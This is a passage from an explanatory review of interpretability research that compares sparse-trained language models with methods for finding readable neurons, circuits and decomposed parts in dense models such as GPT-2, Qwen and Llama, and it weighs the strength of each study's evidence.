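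Eleven neurons were enough to predict "eat". Some respond to single words such as "something", some respond to a hungry character, and some make "eat" more likely. Removing all 11 from the full model cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth. Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which is good evidence that the neuron affects the answer in the expected way.

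For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the target, and the median size was 12. Not all of these circuits were necessary for the prediction. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but the predicted word kept 90 per cent of its probability when they were removed, so the model has other ways to reach it.

Twelve neurons is a small number partly because few neurons are active. Each token activates eight neurons in each of the five layers, so a ten-token prompt activates at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons. Removing 11 random neurons hardly changed the prediction of "eat", but this is a weak control if the researchers drew them from the whole model, since most would have been inactive.

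These circuits are also easier to find than those of Gao and colleagues, which have to work on every prompt in a task. They exclude attention, which still runs in full. The method removes neurons by setting them to zero and looks for circuits that give the right word a high probability, so it could have some of the problems that Drori found. Several 20-neuron circuits gave the right word a higher probability than the full model did.

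### How a dense copy mixes the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test superposition, because its readable neurons can be compared with a dense layer. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the outputs of one sparse layer of 8,192 neurons.

For each neuron in the dense copy, the researchers measured which sparse neurons tended to be active with it. About 150 sparse neurons made up 80 per cent of the total, while each sparse neuron was spread over only about 20 neurons in the copy. The two figures are consistent, because the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons and 8 × 20 is 160. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

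Activity alone could exaggerate the mixing, because two sparse neurons that are active on the same tokens will appear to share the same dense neurons. But the weights also showed mixing. Each dense neuron's weights resembled an average of the weights of its sparse neurons, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The experiment shows that squeezing readable neurons into a smaller layer can produce polysemantic ones, but not that ordinary training does the same, because the copy never learned to predict text.

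### Features that a clean neuron can hide

An earlier attempt to make neurons readable shows how such results can mislead. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) changed the function that each MLP layer applies to its sums so that large values suppress small ones. The new function exponentiates the values, then multiplies each original value by its exponential's share of the total, which turns 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. This shrinks features spread over many neurons but not a feature on one neuron.

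This made the neurons more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after the new function restored the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues suspect this worked partly because it let the models represent the suppressed features again.

For example, a feature might be spread over four neurons as 1, −1, 1 and −1. The new function shrinks these values to 0.44, −0.06, 0.44 and −0.06. LayerNorm then subtracts their average, 0.19, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.25, which restores the original values. The next layer therefore receives the feature at full strength, but the researchers read the neurons before LayerNorm, where the feature looks like weak background activity.

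In a blind test, people judged from the strongest activations whether a neuron had one clear meaning. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons did in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the modified ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. People judged 60 neurons from each, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

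Korznikov and colleagues' model sets every neuron outside the top eight to exactly zero, so those neurons cannot carry weak signals. This rules out the most obvious way for features to mix. Features could still mix in the weaker activations among the top eight, or in the residual stream and attention heads, which have no such limit. The researchers' test sampled only MLP neurons and would not detect such mixing.

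### What each kind of sparsity has achieved

| | Few nonzero weights | Few active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes simpler | The connections between parts | The set of neurons at work on one token |
| Descriptions on new text | 10 to 15% of nonzero weights pass a strict test | Descriptions of neurons give 87% correct predictions |
| Circuits | One per task, with a sixteenth of the edges of a dense model's | One per prompt, median of 12 neurons, with no dense comparison |
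| Price of equal loss | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Eight times as many MLP neurons, in a small story model |

The two percentages in the second row are not comparable, because the first is the share of weights that pass and the second is an average accuracy, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

Activation sparsity looks like the easier way to get neurons that people can describe, at least in small models, but it does much less to simplify their connections. Every MLP neuron in Korznikov and colleagues' model still reads from all 256 residual channels and writes to all 256, so a person who knows what each neuron responds to still has 512 weights per neuron to explain. Only weight sparsity has left few enough connections to trace by hand.

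The existing evidence makes it hard to separate the effects of weight sparsity and activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues' model keeps only a quarter of its activations at each location, so activation sparsity may partly explain why some of its weights are readable. A model with few active neurons might even score better on the weight audit. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, the average neuron is active on one token in 1,024, and its output weights can affect the result only when it is active. A single rule for when the neuron is active might therefore pass the audit for all 256 of its output weights, without making any of the connections easier to follow. No published study appears to have run the weight audit on such a model.

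## The alternative: finding readable parts in dense models

Training with sparse weights or few active neurons produces a new model, but most models people use are dense. If dense models already contain readable parts, researchers could look for them after training and avoid the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that sparse weights require. However, a method built to produce simple parts may produce them even if the model doesn't work that way.

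### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They kept the dense model fixed and trained both a sparse model and a set of bridges between the two models' residual streams, with one bridge before each attention block and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which multiplies the dense activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, and a decoder, which uses another matrix to map sparse activations back to dense ones.

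Left alone, the sparse model could learn to predict text in its own way, and no simple map would connect the two. The training loss therefore has three terms in addition to the usual prediction error:

1. Each encoder has to predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and each decoder has to do the reverse.
2. The program runs the dense model up to a bridge, translates the activations and finishes in the sparse model. The result has to match the dense model's own prediction.
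3. The program starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one, and the result again has to match the dense model's prediction.

The second and third terms matter because a small translation error can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. A four-layer model has eight blocks, and taking each block from one model or the other gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would have trained on all of them, but they used only those that switch models once.

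They then tested whether an edit to the sparse model would carry over to the dense one. They pruned the sparse model for a task and picked a channel in the circuit that seemed important and had a clear meaning. Suppose this channel is 2 on a double-quoted string and −2 on a single-quoted one. Adding −4 changes the double-quote value to the single-quote value. If the bridge links this channel to three dense channels with weights of 0.1, 0 and −0.3, the matching edit to the dense model is −0.4, 0 and 1.2, apart from some rescaling.

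The first test used the string-closing task. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the edit moved the quote-type channel towards its single-quote value. As the edit grew stronger, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

The second test used the task in which a colon follows "while True" and a new line follows "return True". Gao and colleagues bridged another sparse model to the same dense model and edited a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should all end in a colon. On a "return True" prompt, the edit made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpret this as meaning that the edit changed only part of what the dense model represents about the line.

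Both results show that the translated direction affects the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps. Even without a sparse model, a researcher could probably find a direction that changes the quote type, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from those on the other. The bridge adds a link to a circuit that a person can trace, but nobody has checked that each step of that circuit has a counterpart in the dense model. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand.

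They also cite the 0.93 correlation between the two kinds of models' per-token losses as some evidence that the models' circuits are analogous. This is very weak evidence about mechanism, because much of the variation in loss comes from the text. Any competent model of Python will have a low loss on the colon after "while True" and a high loss on the name of a new variable. Even identical errors would not prove that the circuits are analogous, as the four-neuron networks showed. A stricter test would subtract each token's average loss across many models and check whether the remaining losses are still correlated.

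### Splitting trained weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition works directly on the dense model's weights. It expresses them as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of those parts on any one input.

In the recent versions, each part is a *rank-one* piece of a weight matrix. It reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output, in proportion to how strongly the first is present. Take a layer that turns x and y into 2x + y and x + 2y. All four weights are nonzero, but there are several ways to split them into two rank-one parts:

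| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| By sum and difference | Adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs | Adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second |
| By input | Adds 2x to the first output and x to the second | Adds y to the first output and 2y to the second |

If x and y are always either equal or opposite, the split by sum and difference needs only one part for each example, while the split by input needs both. If only one of x and y is nonzero at a time, the reverse is true. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

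*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on each input. But each part was as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these parts with rank-one pieces and tested which ones a model needs by weakening the others at random.

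The 2026 method, VPD, produced the circuit for "her" described earlier. A second network estimates the importance of each part at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part's importance is 0.3, running that part at any strength from 30 to 100 per cent should not change the model's prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts with five loss terms. Two penalise changes in the prediction, one when the strengths are random and one when an adversary chooses the most damaging strengths. The third keeps total importance low at each token. The fourth discourages parts that are important on many tokens, because a single part could otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms. The fifth keeps the sum of the parts close to the original weights.

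The researchers gave the method 38,912 possible parts for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. The number used stayed about the same when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. This is some evidence that the number used reflects the model and not just how many parts are available. By contrast, larger versions of the replacement networks they used for comparison had more features, because broad features split into narrower ones.

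The parts leave out a noticeable share of what the model can do. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

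In a case study of angle brackets, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". The resulting circuit for this prediction has 158 parts if it has to withstand an adversary and 14 if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues' circuit for a similar task, closing strings, has 12 nodes and nine edges. This doesn't show that sparse training made the mechanism simpler, because the models and training text differ and nobody has tested the nine-edge circuit against an adversary.

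The method can find mechanisms that span multiple attention heads. In the second layer of this model, one query part and one key part work together across most of the heads to direct attention to recent tokens. Studying each head separately would have divided this mechanism into several pieces.

Both of these parts are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. This points to a limitation, because the method separates mechanisms partly by when they are important. A commenter in the online discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that the method would have trouble separating several circuits that are all active on every token. Very general functions, which may be among the most important, could therefore be the hardest to separate.

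Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing what one emoticon-related part writes, which made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A small add-on trained with 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit. The researchers had picked the task because the model seemed to have parts devoted to it.

In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But the published decomposition is of a small model, and it becomes inaccurate when the adversary has enough time to search.

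### Replacing one matrix with two sparse ones

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a more efficient way to divide a dense model. They replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, which creates a layer of new units between the original matrix's inputs and outputs. The first matrix determines which inputs each unit reads, and the second determines which outputs it writes to.

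An algorithm adjusts the two matrices in turn, keeping only a fixed number of nonzero entries, so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as the original on a sample of text. Another version uses no text and makes the product match the original weights as closely as possible, but it preserves the model's behaviour less well when the matrices are very sparse.

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with a version that had half as many nonzero weights. A sample of 16,384 tokens was enough to keep the rise in loss to 0.0009. They compared this method with *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate part of a model using features that are rarely active, and with a modified version of VPD. These needed between 2 and 4.2 million tokens to reach a similar loss, so the new method used less than 1 per cent as much data.

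The comparison with VPD is limited because it doesn't use the method Bushnaq and colleagues recommend. With its original objective, VPD never matched the other methods' loss on this matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues used a version that learns to copy the matrix's output.

Next, to look for circuits, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and kept the highest-ranked ones. The new method generally needed far fewer edges. In one test, the model had to complete a range of years with a later year. Preserving its full score took 12,303 edges with a sparser version of the new method and 184,320 with a transcoder.

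Much of this 15-fold difference comes from the design of the units. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 features. The new units have about 768 edges each on average, so their circuit probably contains about 16. The transcoder circuit therefore has roughly three times as many units, with about five times as many edges per unit. The sparser version raised the model's loss by 0.008, about nine times as much as the version with half the original number of weights did.

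To test whether splitting a matrix in two was enough by itself, Yan and colleagues factored the same matrix exactly, without making the factors sparse. The resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse version did, but on some tasks they needed no more units. The clearest benefit of sparsity is therefore fewer connections per unit.

They found similar advantages in edge counts in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. For the largest model, 2,048 tokens were enough to fit the sparse matrices, while the baselines used between 67 and 200 million. They replaced only one matrix in each Qwen model, so this doesn't show that the method can make a whole large model readable. Even replacing both matrices of one MLP layer in GPT-2 gave more mixed results, with a transcoder sometimes doing as well or better.

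### A direct comparison with sparse pretraining

In the most relevant test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. Small errors in each matrix added up, so they trained the nonzero values further without adding connections. They compared the result with a model of the same dimensions that they trained from scratch with sparse weights, using Gao and colleagues' approach.

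| | Tokens used | Nonzero weights in the 48 matrices | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factored model matched the sparse model's loss with 0.7 per cent as many tokens, not counting those used to train GPT-2 itself. Leaving those out is fair if the aim is to explain an existing model, but the result doesn't show that factoring is a way to build a sparse model from scratch with less training.

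The sparse model was also a very mild version of the ones in the main experiment:

| | Yan and colleagues' sparse model | Gao and colleagues' sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 31.5% | About 0.1% in the sparsest |
| Activation sparsity | None | A quarter of activations kept |
| Residual channels | 768 | 2,048 in most models |
| What pruning could remove | MLP neurons | MLP neurons, attention channels, and residual reads and writes |

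Yan and colleagues also evaluated the sparse model 58 per cent of the way through its training schedule, before it had reached its final sparsity. The gains that Gao and colleagues reported came from making models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, which this comparison did not test. The comparison shows that factoring can match mild sparse pretraining at GPT-2's width, but it leaves open whether factoring can replace the full method.

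The circuits were about equally large on two tasks, completing a range of years and choosing a gendered pronoun. Removing the sparse model's circuits barely lowered its performance, and sometimes raised it, on the other two tasks, which were completing a function's documentation and identifying which of two people receives something. The factored model's circuits passed this test on both. The sparse model's circuits may have failed because both tasks involve copying names from earlier in the text, which attention does, and those circuits could include only MLP neurons. The sparse model may also not have learned these tasks well.

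The factored model is still much harder to trace by hand than Gao and colleagues' models. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights across 36,864 units, or about 730 per unit. In the three circuits that Gao and colleagues read by hand, each component had between 10 and 47 edges. Yan and colleagues also warn that their circuits are not unique, because the units can change with the sample text, the starting values and the number of weights allowed.

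### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers may not always need to construct new units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the existing MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model with about 460,000 such neurons. They compared the neurons with features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features.

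The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. A circuit needed about 200 neurons to be almost completely sufficient and necessary for the task, with everything else in the MLPs held at its average. This circuit is about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and finding it required no extra training.

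Earlier studies probably missed this because of which activations they used and how they estimated each neuron's effect. Many treated each channel of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. One would expect this if MLP neurons have a privileged basis and residual channels do not. The team also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

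They then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The program found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions had a clear meaning. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model output the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

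These results weaken one argument for special training, that behaviour in dense models is spread over too many neurons to isolate. They also weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders by default, since plain neurons did about as well here. But not every network has readable neurons. Saha and colleagues found the modules in their tanh networks only after a change of basis.

The circuits still need many connections. When Arora and colleagues kept 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 per cent of the behaviour. The circuits also don't explain what determines which tokens an attention head attends to. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas example, 23 of the 257 neurons that the program found, or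 9 per cent, have clear descriptions.

Dense models can therefore have small sets of relevant neurons without having simple connections between them. This makes special training harder to justify for finding which neurons matter for a known task, but it still has a clear advantage for following each step from one neuron to the next.

### Comparing the two routes

An analyst who traces a sparse model's nonzero weights is studying the model itself, not an approximation of it. A pruned circuit can still misrepresent the model, but anyone can check it against the full set of connections. However, the models people use are dense, and a sparse model's circuits are informative about them only if both kinds of model work in similar ways. The evidence for that is mainly a few shared failures and the two steering tests.

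Decomposition analyzes the model researchers want to understand, but the parts it finds may reflect the method's own objective. VPD rewards parts that the model rarely needs, and Yan and colleagues' method requires units with few connections. Either method could produce such parts even if the model has no natural division. In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their goal of finding a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

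One test for this is to decompose the same model several times from different random starts and see whether the same parts appear each time. Another is to decompose a copy with shuffled weights, much as Filan and colleagues did when they measured clustering. If the shuffled copy gave equally simple parts, their simplicity would be weak evidence about what the model had learned. Arora and colleagues partly avoid the problem because training has already fixed the neurons, but they still choose which neurons to keep and how to group them.

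Bridges are meant to combine the benefits of both routes, but they have some of the weaknesses of each. They require a new sparse model, and the loss trains the translation to work even if the two models originally computed things differently.

The bracket task would allow a more direct test of whether the sparse and dense models share a mechanism. Researchers could decompose one of the dense models that fail on long lists and look for parts that average the number of opening brackets, as the sparse model's circuit does. Finding such parts would be much stronger evidence than similar losses.
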